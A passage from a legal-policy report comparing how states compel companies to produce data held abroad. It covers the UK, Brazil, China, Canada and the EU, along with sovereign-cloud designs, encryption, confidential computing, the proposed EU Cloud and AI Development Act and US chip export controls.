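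Prosecutors had also expected practical difficulties. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues* (2026) described a Eurojust report in February on problems with notifications, deadlines and differing national models. Eurojust has since launched a hub to help national authorities use the new orders. On November 26 and 27, cybercrime prosecutors and judges met at its headquarters to discuss how they were adapting, according to Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026). These accounts concern how ready governments were, and it will take longer to establish whether the orders produce evidence faster than treaty requests did.

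### Britain's overseas orders and the notices to Apple

Under Britain's Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, a judge can order a company abroad to produce stored data that it possesses or controls, normally within seven days. The judge can do this only if the company operates or is based in a country that has a suitable agreement with Britain, and the data is likely to have substantial value to an investigation or trial for a serious offense. A company that disobeys risks being held in contempt of court.

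Britain could use the act in the United States once the two countries' executive agreement took effect in 2022, though British authorities have used that agreement mostly for wiretaps. The agreement gave Britain American consent in advance, whereas Belgium had claimed that its demand to Yahoo had no effect abroad that required consent.

The notices to Apple come from a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It lets the government issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. That can include removing encryption the company itself has applied. The act applies to companies because they offer telecommunications services to people in Britain, and a notice can require a company outside the country to take action there. The recipient may not reveal the notice without permission.

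In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple in January to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users in other countries. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection. Apple cannot decrypt files protected by this service, so it could have obeyed only by changing how the service worked.

Apple instead stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users' data. The government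 does not confirm or deny individual notices, so the public knows their terms mainly from the press.

Because Apple offers its service in Britain, Britain has a reasonable claim to regulate the backups Apple sells to people in London, but a much weaker claim over the backup of someone in Ohio who has never used the service in Britain. The second notice reportedly corrected this jurisdictional problem but not the technical one. Security researchers have long argued that a system built to give one government access is easier for others to attack or demand access to.

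Apple's response gave the government part of what it wanted, even though Apple never built the access that Britain had reportedly demanded. Apple holds the keys to the backups of users without Advanced Data Protection, so it can read most of that data and produce it in response to a valid order.

### Brazil's Marco Civil

Brazil asserts jurisdiction over foreign companies that offer services there, and it also puts pressure on their local subsidiaries. Article 11 of the 2014 Marco Civil da Internet applies Brazilian law to the collection, storage and processing of data if at least one of those acts takes place in Brazil. It covers the contents of communications if at least one of the devices is in Brazil. The rule applies to a foreign company if it offers its service to the Brazilian public or if any company in its group has an establishment in the country.

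Under the second alternative, a court does not have to decide whether a local subsidiary controls its parent's data, a question American courts have struggled with. Technology companies had argued that their Brazilian offices only sold advertising and could not open a mailbox. The Marco Civil makes the local office jointly liable for a fine on the foreign company. The fine can reach 10% of the group's revenue in Brazil, and a court can suspend the company's data operations.

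Brazilian judges have also used criminal law against local staff, which can put pressure on a multinational company even if its servers are abroad. In March 2016 police in São Paulo arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because WhatsApp had not produced messages in a drug case. Facebook owned WhatsApp but ran it as a separate operation, and WhatsApp said it did not have the messages. Another judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day.

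A federation of Brazilian technology companies asked the Supreme Federal Court to confirm that prosecutors had to use the mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States to obtain data. On February 23, 2023, the court unanimously held that the treaty was valid, but that Brazilian authorities could also order providers directly to hand over data under Article 11 of the Marco Civil and Article 18 of the Budapest Convention.

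The ruling settled what Brazilian law permits, but it could not lift the American ban on giving message contents to foreign governments. An American provider could still be fined in Brazil for refusing an order or held liable in the United States for complying. The Budapest Convention supports the court's position less fully than the ruling suggests. Its provision on companies that offer services in a country covers only subscriber information, so an order for messages must rest on the provision on control of data or on Brazilian law alone.

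### China's National Intelligence Law

Whether China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies depends on who the company is. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 10 lets them work inside and outside China. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

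The text does not mention data that Chinese companies store abroad, their foreign subsidiaries, or any duty to build secret access into products. It also does not require a judge to approve a request. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organizations, but the law gives companies no clear way to challenge a request on that basis.

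Many Western governments infer that Beijing could order a Chinese cloud or social media company to fetch a foreign customer's data. The inference is reasonable, because a parent company in Shenzhen is under Chinese jurisdiction, and if its staff can log in to a server in Frankfurt, it could comply as easily as Microsoft could from Redmond. But the inference rests on broad legal wording and the company's position, and does not show that Beijing has ever issued such an order.

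Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, disputes the broad reading. In 2018 it submitted a declaration by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the US Federal Communications Commission. The firm argued that Chinese law did not let the government force equipment makers to install backdoors, and that the intelligence law did not bind Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that legal limits do little in practice to constrain the Chinese government. If he is right, the wording of Article 7 matters less than whether the company's management and engineers are in China.

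A decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission gives firmer evidence about access. In May 2025 the commission fined TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, 530 million euros. It found that staff in China could remotely access European users' data, and that TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The commission did not find that the Chinese government had obtained the data, and TikTok said that Chinese authorities had never asked it for such data.

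### Canada's order against OVHcloud

The French company OVHcloud advertises itself as an alternative to American providers, which are exposed to US orders. On April 19, 2024, Canadian police obtained a production order against OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary in a national security investigation. The police wanted subscriber information and other account data linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia, but not the contents of any messages.

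Both companies resisted. The subsidiary said its parent held the records, and the parent said it did not operate in Canada and that the French blocking statute forbade it to answer. The responsible French ministry confirmed in two letters that direct disclosure would be illegal, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. Each violation of the statute can bring a six-month prison term and a fine of 90,000 euros. OVHcloud had already preserved the data, and the French justice ministry promised to speed up a treaty request.

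On September 25, 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order against both companies. She found that the subsidiary had possession or control of the data because it could have data preserved and had previously helped the police with a foreign address. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because OVHcloud ran data centers there and its website presented the group as one global business. She thought that a French prosecution was unlikely and that the interest in national security outweighed comity.

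In privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands argues against both findings. He says the subsidiary's past help showed only cooperation, just as someone who borrows a tool from their parents for a neighbor does not control the parents' tools. American courts have given some weight to the opposite view. A Missouri judge, for example, relied on a subsidiary's past success in getting documents from its German parent. But heise online reports that the Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to its parent's data in Europe. If the parent can refuse, its earlier consent is weak evidence that the subsidiary controls the data.

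The lawyer's objection to "virtual presence" concerns the precedent behind it, *Brecknell*, a 2018 case about the advertising site Craigslist. The Court of Appeal of British Columbia allowed a production order against a company with no physical presence in Canada. Craigslist had told the police that it would comply with such an order, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected the court's authority. The judges in *Brecknell* also recognized that Canada's parliament must legislate expressly to override international law's limits on acts abroad. The section on production orders does not mention foreign companies.

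OVHcloud also had a stronger case for the treaty route than the Bank of Nova Scotia did. The alternative route in the Cayman Islands had produced no bank records, whereas France had offered to handle a Canadian request quickly, for data that everyone agreed existed and that nobody could now delete. The main argument for the judge's approach is that the police may use a treaty but don't have to try it before using their domestic powers. That may be correct as Canadian law, but it does not explain why the police needed to use the option that would make a company commit an offense in France.

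The judge gave OVHcloud until October 27, 2025 to produce the data, and the company asked the Ontario Superior Court to review and halt the order. On July 31, 2026, OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstructing justice. It said it would contest the charges and that France could process a treaty request within weeks. Canada can enforce any fine more easily than Belgium could against Yahoo, because OVHcloud's group has two data centers in Canada.

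The Canadian parliament has meanwhile considered a less coercive measure, Bill C-22, which reached third reading in the House of Commons in 2026. Under the bill, courts could authorize police to request subscriber information and transmission data directly from foreign platforms. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thinks this would probably weaken privacy safeguards. But a request has an advantage over the order against OVHcloud, because it doesn't imply that Canada can compel every company its citizens use.

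### KBR v Serious Fraud Office

The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result from the Ontario judge in a case with a similar corporate structure. Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating suspected bribery by a British subsidiary of KBR, Inc., an American engineering company. In July 2017 officers of the parent came to London for a meeting, and investigators handed one of them a notice demanding documents that KBR, Inc. held abroad. The Criminal Justice Act 1987 makes it an offense to disobey such a notice without a reasonable excuse.

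A lower court upheld the notice because KBR, Inc. had a "sufficient connection" with Britain. The company's compliance staff had approved some of the payments under investigation. In February 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. KBR, Inc. had never carried on business in Britain, and courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate foreigners' conduct abroad unless it makes that intention clear, which it had not done in the 1987 act. Parliament had also created a system of mutual legal assistance with its own safeguards, and investigators could bypass those safeguards if a judge invented a looser test.

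The court did not question Britain's power to make a British company produce documents it keeps abroad. It left Parliament free to write a wider rule, as Parliament had done for stored electronic data in 2019. KBR, Inc. had a weaker connection with Britain than OVHcloud has with Canada, where the group sells services and operates servers. But the reasoning would help OVHcloud, because the Canadian law does not mention companies abroad either, and the Canadian judge filled that gap with her own connection test.

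### The rules compared

| Rule | Hook | Reach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 18(1)(a) | Control by a person in the territory | Any stored data | Left to national law |
| Budapest Convention, Article 18(1)(b) | Service | Subscriber information | Left to national law |
| Belgian cooperation duties | Service actively aimed at Belgium | Identification data, call data and help with wiretaps | Fines: 44,000 euros for Yahoo, half conditional; 30,000 euros for Skype |
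| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Service, through a representative in the EU | Stored data, including contents | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover |
| UK overseas production order | Control, in a country with an agreement | Stored electronic data | Contempt of court |
| UK technical capability notice | Service | Technical changes, including abroad | Court injunction |
| Brazil's Marco Civil | Service, or a group company in Brazil | Data collected in Brazil; communications with one end there | Up to 10% of the group's Brazilian revenue; suspension |
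| China's National Intelligence Law | Being a Chinese organization or citizen | Help with intelligence work; use for data abroad is an inference | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| Canadian production order, as applied to OVHcloud | Control for the subsidiary; "virtual presence" for the parent | Account data on foreign servers | Criminal charges, which OVHcloud contests |
| UK fraud notice, after *KBR* | Presence in Britain | Does not cover a foreign company with no business there | Prosecution |

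## Attempts to keep foreign orders out, 2018 to 2026

France's blocking statute did not protect OVHcloud from the Canadian order. Since 2018 the European Union and China have added newer barriers to their data laws, forbidding companies to obey foreign orders. Cloud companies have also begun to sell *sovereign clouds*, services designed to keep foreign governments from reaching data through the operator. The most effective designs leave the operator with no readable data to hand over.

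### Article 48 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Under Article 48, a foreign order to hand over personal data is "recognised or enforceable in any manner" only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article is not a complete ban, because it still allows data to be sent abroad on the regulation's other grounds.

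In June 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). Under the guidelines, a company that answers a foreign order needs a legal basis from the list in Article 6 for using the data and a separate ground for sending it outside the EU, and the order alone provides neither.

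Suppose an American court orders an Irish cloud company with an office in Boston to disclose a customer's messages. The GDPR allows a company to use data to fulfill a legal duty, but the duty must come from the law of the EU or a member state. Ireland's treaty with the United States does not create such a duty, because it provides for requests between governments. The company could instead claim a legitimate interest in avoiding punishment. The European Data Protection Board accepts that basis only in exceptional cases, and in an earlier opinion on the CLOUD Act it concluded that the customer's rights outweighed this interest. Disclosure may be allowed in some emergencies, such as a search for an abducted child. Otherwise the board advises companies to refuse and refer the foreign authority to the treaty.

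The Irish company may therefore have to choose which law to break. If it discloses the messages, regulators can fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If it refuses, the American judge can hold it in contempt and go after its assets in Boston. The company cannot use the special motion under the CLOUD Act, because the EU has no executive agreement with the United States. A cloud company that handles data on a customer's behalf must also normally inform the customer of the order and follow the customer's instructions, but an American judge can forbid it to tell the customer.

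American prosecutors can most easily obtain an order against an American parent company, which then asks its Irish subsidiary for the data. The board says that Article 48 does not cover this situation, because the authority and the company it addresses are in the same country. The subsidiary must still pass the two tests before it sends the data. The second may be easy to pass if the parent is certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, because the EU has accepted since July 2023 that certified American companies protect personal data adequately.

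### Business data and China's Article 36

The GDPR covers only data about people. Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has applied a similar rule to other data that cloud companies hold in the EU, such as engineering designs or readings from factory machines. The companies must take adequate technical, legal and organizational measures to stop foreign governments from obtaining this data where their access would conflict with EU or national law.

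If no international agreement covers the order, a cloud company faced with such a conflict may comply only when the foreign legal system meets three conditions. It must require the order to be specific and to give reasons, including why it is proportionate. It must let the company object before a court. That court must have the power to consider the interests that EU law protects. The company must then hand over as little data as possible and tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for a criminal investigation.

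An ordinary American warrant might pass much of this test, since it names an account, a judge has approved it, and the provider can ask a court to quash it. A broad intelligence order would be less likely to pass. The company makes the initial assessment itself, although it can ask a national authority for an opinion.

Article 28 of the Data Act requires cloud companies to publish which jurisdiction the infrastructure behind each service falls under, and to describe their measures against foreign access. The jurisdiction disclosure covers the infrastructure, not the company's owner, so an American company can truthfully list Ireland for a data center in Dublin. A customer who wants to know which governments can give the operator orders has to look up the ownership separately.

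China's rule is simpler and stricter. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving foreign courts or police any data stored in mainland China without the approval of the Chinese authorities. It covers personal and other data alike and lists no exceptions. A violation can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000, if the consequences are serious. A company that refused to disclose data to an American court could lose more than that in about two weeks if it were fined $50,000 a day, as Marc Rich once was. But the Chinese authorities can also revoke a company's business license, a far greater threat to a company based in China.

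Article 36 covers only data stored in China, so it does not protect a Chinese company's data in Frankfurt. Like the French statute in *Aérospatiale*, it also does not remove an American court's power to order production. All these laws give a company a reason to refuse a foreign order and a judge a reason to hesitate before issuing one, but the company is still able to comply.

### Microsoft's evidence to the French Senate

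On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France managers under oath. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) names them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. The senators asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's agreement. He answered, "No, I can't guarantee that," according to press coverage quoted in Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*.

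Carniaux qualified the answer by saying that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded and tries to redirect the American authorities to the customer, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. It also uses encryption and other technical safeguards. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* adds that, by Microsoft's account, no European company or public body had yet been affected. Microsoft still provides the data if an American court compels it to.

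This answer followed directly from the CLOUD Act, and any American provider would have had to give the same one, but many news reports treated it as a confession. The statement about past practice was more informative, but it soon went out of date because Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 include one organization in the EU or EFTA countries. The testimony does not show how much American intelligence agencies obtain. A Sénat report on a later bill lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a presidential order on intelligence gathering and the CLOUD Act among the rules that threaten the confidentiality of hosted data.

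### Local storage, subsidiaries and trustees

American cloud companies have responded to European worries mainly by moving the storage and processing of European customers' data to Europe. Microsoft completed a program to do this in February 2025. Keeping data in Europe makes it easier to comply with European privacy rules and protects the data from governments that have power only over machines on their own soil, but it doesn't protect the data from an American order under the CLOUD Act.

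A local subsidiary adds some protection. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first site in eastern Germany. German companies run it with staff who live in the EU, and its systems are separate from Amazon's other clouds. This separation weakens the argument that Amazon has the practical ability to obtain the data, but Amazon keeps its rights as owner. If an American judge ordered Amazon to make the German companies disclose data, their directors could refuse because the disclosure would break European law. Amazon could then replace the directors, but that would take time and probably become public. The subsidiary therefore makes secret or routine disclosure harder but does not rule out an order.

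In 2016, Microsoft tried a stricter design for its German cloud. A subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom acted as trustee and controlled access to customers' data, and Microsoft's engineers could enter the systems only with the trustee's permission and under its supervision. If Microsoft had been served with a US warrant, it could not have logged in by itself or ordered the trustee to do so. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, lacked some of its features, and failed commercially. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021, before any court had tested the design.

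### European licensees and ownership caps

In France, some French companies run American software themselves. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's office programs and cloud platform. S3NS, a subsidiary of the defense company Thales, offers Google's cloud software. The American companies supply the software and its updates, but French staff operate the machines and hold the passwords.

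An American order to Google for a file at S3NS should therefore produce nothing, because Google does not own the operator and cannot log in. In theory Google could hide code in an update to send the file out, but the CLOUD Act covers data a company controls and does not require it to break into someone else's system. S3NS also inspects updates before installing them. An order to Thales would be a greater threat, because Thales does business in the United States. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a judge that those dealings gave the court power over Thales in this case, as with the Swiss parent in *Marc Rich*.

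A licensee is better protected against disclosure than against a loss of supply. If the American company stopped sending updates, the service would keep running at first but gradually become less secure.

The French cybersecurity agency certifies such services under a standard called SecNumCloud. Since 2022 the standard has included rules against foreign law as well as technical ones:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
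- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or voting rights, and all of them together may hold no more than 39%.
- These shareholders may not have a veto or appoint most of the managers.
- A supplier from outside the EU must not have the practical ability to obtain customers' data.

S3NS qualified in December 2025, and Bleu has sought the same certificate. The rules match the American tests of control quite well. The 24% cap is just below the 25% of voting shares that American banking law treats as control, and the rule on suppliers addresses the test of practical ability. The rules work less well when a European company does business abroad itself. OVHcloud is French and holds the certificate for one of its services, but an ownership cap could not stop a Canadian order based on the group's presence in Canada.

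Some French legislators proposed a bill that would have required public bodies to include terms in their cloud hosting contracts excluding the application of foreign extraterritorial laws, according to an Assemblée nationale report. The Senate's law committee narrowed the bill, partly because the original wording conflicted with principles of procurement law. More fundamentally, a contract cannot override a statute. An American company that signed such a clause would still have to obey a warrant, and the French customer could only sue it afterward.

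### Who holds the keys

Unlike the other designs, encryption can make an order useless without changing who owns or runs the service. How well it works depends on who holds the key. By default, most cloud companies manage the keys themselves, which offers little protection against a court order. Some let the customer create a key and upload it to the provider's key store, but the provider can still use that key whenever its systems need the data, so this changes little in law.

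An operator can read a stored file unless the key stays outside its systems. A hospital in Lyon might encrypt its backups on its own computers and send only the encrypted copies to an American cloud provider. As with Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an order to the provider would produce only unreadable files. The American authorities would then need to get the key from the hospital, usually through a treaty request to France.

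This protection has limits even for stored data. If the hospital loses its key, it loses the backups too. Encryption keeps the files secret, but the provider can still delete them or refuse access to them.

### Data in use and AI

Encrypted backups are safe partly because nobody computes with them. A processor normally needs readable data to search a mailbox, add up a column or run an AI model. If the Lyon hospital asks a cloud service to summarize a patient's file, the hospital's key server must release a key, and the file then sits unencrypted in the memory of the operator's machine.

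The European Data Protection Board made the same distinction in its 2021 recommendations on transferring data outside the EU. It accepted strong encryption with keys held in Europe as effective protection for backups. For cloud services that need readable data, it could not think of a technical measure that would prevent access by a foreign government whose powers went too far.

AI makes this weakness more important. For a chatbot or coding agent to be useful, the model must be able to read the contract, medical record or source code that a customer sends. The operator's machines then hold both the question and the answer in readable form. Operators often keep them for some time to detect abuse, and a court order may override a promise to delete them. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing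 it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers for whom it stored no logs.

Mathematicians have found ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, a technique called homomorphic encryption. It multiplies the amount of computation so much that it has been impractical for large AI models. The main alternative is confidential computing, which relies on special processors and works roughly as follows:

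1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, measures the software loaded there and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip.
2. The customer checks the signature, confirms that the software is the expected version, and only then sends the key to the data.
3. The processor decrypts the data inside the chip. Whatever it writes to ordinary memory, it encrypts first, so the operator's administrators see only scrambled text.

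Some of Nvidia's AI chips support this, so a customer can in principle use a model on an American company's machines without letting the company read the prompts. The customer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the operator. For European customers, this often means trusting another American company, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia make most of the processors involved.

Confidential computing is also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was attached between the processor and its memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the operator of a data center always has. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee or an order to copy what the administrators can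 see, but less well against an operator that a government could compel to tamper with its own hardware. The CLOUD Act contains no power to compel such tampering. An order under section 702 of FISA can require a provider to give the government technical assistance, but courts have not publicly decided whether that could extend to an attack of this kind.

A customer that needs more certainty can download a published model and run it on its own hardware. No foreign operator then holds the data, but the customer cannot use the strongest models, which their developers offer only as a service.

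### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, published on June 3, 2026, proposed a common EU test for all of these designs. It also covers research and faster permits for data centers. Its sovereignty rules apply when public bodies buy cloud services, including AI systems they use remotely. The rules cover only how a provider delivers an AI system, not the system itself or the model underneath, so a ministry could apparently buy a fully approved European service that runs an American model.

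The Commission reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, and that three companies from outside the EU control more than 70%. It says the special European versions that cloud companies have launched "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because the data is still subject to foreign laws and decisions made abroad can still interrupt the service.

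The proposal creates four "Union assurance levels". Any cloud service that public bodies buy would have to meet at least level 1, for which providers can assess themselves. Levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit at the provider's expense, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Each member state would assess which public activities matter for public order, in fields such as defense, justice and health, and decide which of the three upper levels those activities need. The Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels. Only services at level 3 or 4 should store classified EU information.

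A national authority would recognize a service after checking the evidence, and authorities in other member states would have 60 days to object. If the authorities could not agree, the Commission would decide. The service's level would then apply throughout the EU, so the provider would not need a separate certificate for each country.

Article 18 of the proposal deals with providers under foreign control. They could seek level 3 only if the Commission had approved their home country, and the article offers no such route to level 4. The country would have to meet six conditions:

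1. The EU has found that it protects personal data adequately.
2. It has no power over the provider that conflicts with the Data Act's rules on government access.
3. It cannot force the provider to degrade or interrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
4. It does not obstruct the supply of the provider's most advanced technology.
5. Its market is open to European cloud services.
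6. It gives European providers equal access to its own public contracts.

The United States would almost certainly fail today because its sanctions and export controls can force a company to cut off a foreign customer. That conflicts with the third and fourth conditions, whatever happens to the CLOUD Act. Close partners might have trouble too, because most states have sanctions laws. Britain's secret notices to technology companies could also be an obstacle.

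The proposal is not yet law, and its text was still a draft on November 30, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access*. The European Parliament's summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), confirms that Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states. The detailed criteria for each level are in an annex that the Commission could later amend on its own and would have to review at least every 18 months. Adoption would therefore not end the argument over how strict the levels should be.

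Public bodies would also have to pay to move their systems. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, approved the plan in its opinion *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) but asked that the summary of costs and benefits include migration costs.

### The American reply

On November 23, 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable on how to defend the CLOUD Act. Reuters obtained the cable, and other outlets summarized the Reuters story a week later. Rubio told diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the act (The News International, *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns*, 2026) and to challenge rules that could cost American companies contracts abroad (International Business Times, *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback*, 2026). Kasanmascheff reports that the cable singled out SecNumCloud and the EU proposal,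 which could bar American companies from some government contracts.

Diplomats have until December 19 to raise the matter with their counterparts. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), another summary of the agency's story, adds that the government has not published the cable. The cable followed similar talking points in July, which responded to fears that Washington could shut off American technology.

The timing suggests that the United States wants to influence the EU law while Parliament and the Council can still change it. The United States could remove part of the objection by concluding an executive agreement with the EU. But the agreement would not affect sanctions or export controls, so the United States would still fail the test for level 3.

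### Protectionism and sovereignty

The proposal itself gives some support to the charge of protectionism, because it contains provisions that a law meant only to keep out foreign orders would not need. Its first general objective is the competitiveness of Europe's cloud and AI industry. Two of the six conditions in Article 18 concern market access for European companies, which has nothing to do with who can read a ministry's files. Public buyers would also have to give some credit for European technology and hardware, and the Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120 for this.

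The ownership rules are easier to defend, because Carniaux confirmed that an American provider cannot promise to keep data from the American authorities. World Trade Organization rules on government procurement allow measures necessary to protect public order, and the Commission relies on that exception. Whether that argument would succeed depends on how many contracts are assigned to the upper levels, because excluding American companies from defense and police systems would be much easier to justify than excluding them from every town hall.

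The United States has used the same reasoning. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, largely because Beijing might order ByteDance to hand over Americans' data. The law treats a company as under a foreign adversary's control if owners from that country hold at least 20% of it, a stricter limit than SecNumCloud's 24%. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. American officials can reply that the United States is France's ally, not a hostile power. That is a good argument about how likely abuse is, but officials who make it are accepting that ownership can matter.

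European governments have also been inconsistent. The GDPR's preamble warns that laws reaching beyond a country's borders may breach international law, yet since August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge in Lyon order an American company to produce messages wherever it stores them. The proposed cloud law would also leave duties of cooperation under EU law untouched, so European investigators could still obtain data from a sovereign cloud. The EU can no longer object in principle to governments obtaining data through the company that controls it, though it can point to its regulation's broader court review of conflicts of law as a safeguard.

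American companies run most of Europe's cloud, while European companies run little of America's, so the same legal principle gives Washington far more power over European data than Brussels has over American data. A government can accept that the CLOUD Act is lawful and still decide that another state should not be able to obtain its most sensitive files. It then has to decide which files those are, and whether protecting them is worth a higher price or an inferior service. For an ordinary school or town council, Microsoft's figures suggest that the risk of disclosure to American police is small, and encrypting stored files well may be a better use of the money than changing provider.

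## US controls on computing power that follow company headquarters, 2023 to 2026

Under the EU's proposed cloud law, a country whose export controls can interrupt a service would fail the test for level 3. Export controls require a government license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can restrict what a machine does and for whom, whereas the CLOUD Act only requires a company to preserve or hand over data. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of the American controls. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 to slow the country's military modernization and surveillance. Over the next four years it extended the restriction to chips that Chinese-owned companies buy in other countries, and then to chips that they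 only rent there.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 1,000 Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia. It sends its code and training data to Johor over the internet, trains a model on the chips, and downloads the finished model to Shenzhen. The chips stay in Johor, and the company never receives their design. The model that crosses the border is the company's own work.

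In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but not download.

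After October 2022, a Chinese company could rent chips that US controls barred it from buying. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta. The buyer was an Indonesian telecoms company, so the sale did not count as an export to a Chinese company.

### Following the chip, the person or the headquarters

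Some US export rules apply to American technology wherever it goes, so a Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server to another Malaysian company may need a license from the US government. Other rules restrict what Americans may do, even with foreign goods. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a license to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A headquarters rule depends on where a company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its chain of owners, is based.

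In the cases about stored data, a company's home state mattered because that state could give the company orders. Most of the export rules instead use headquarters to identify the customers that other companies may not supply. The United States has little power over an AI company in Beijing, so it regulates the exporters and data centers that might serve that company.

Many of those data centers are not American either. The United States cannot regulate a Malaysian operator in Johor on the basis of territory or nationality, so it relies on the American technology in the chips and on the danger to its own security. The European Community rejected a similar claim of jurisdiction in its 1982 protest.

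### The license rule of November 2023

Until 2023 the chip controls depended mainly on the country of destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy chips for use there. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with headquarters in a listed country, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The same applies if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. The listed countries are those in Country Group D:5, more than 20 states under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers Macau.

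A test based on where a company is registered would have been easy to avoid. Alibaba's top holding company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Hangzhou.

The 2023 rule applied to the company that received the chips, so a company headquartered in Malaysia could still buy them and rent them to Alibaba.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers, including the people who ultimately owned them, and to keep records such as payment details and internet addresses. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to make the same checks, and American providers would have had to stop dealing with resellers that failed to do so. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI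 models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal applied to American providers wherever their machines were. The government would have learned who their Chinese customers were, but the proposal did not ban those customers in general. It would not have covered a Malaysian operator that bought its own chips and did not resell anyone else's service.

The department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the reports on AI training, but an older order supporting the identity checks remained in force.

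### Limits on American operators in the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Its requirements depended on the operator's headquarters as well as the customer's. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could apply for a universal authorization to build data centers in most of the world without a license for each shipment.

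The authorization required an operator to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and allowed no more than 7% in any other single country. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States. The government thus used its power over American companies to limit how much of their computing could be abroad.

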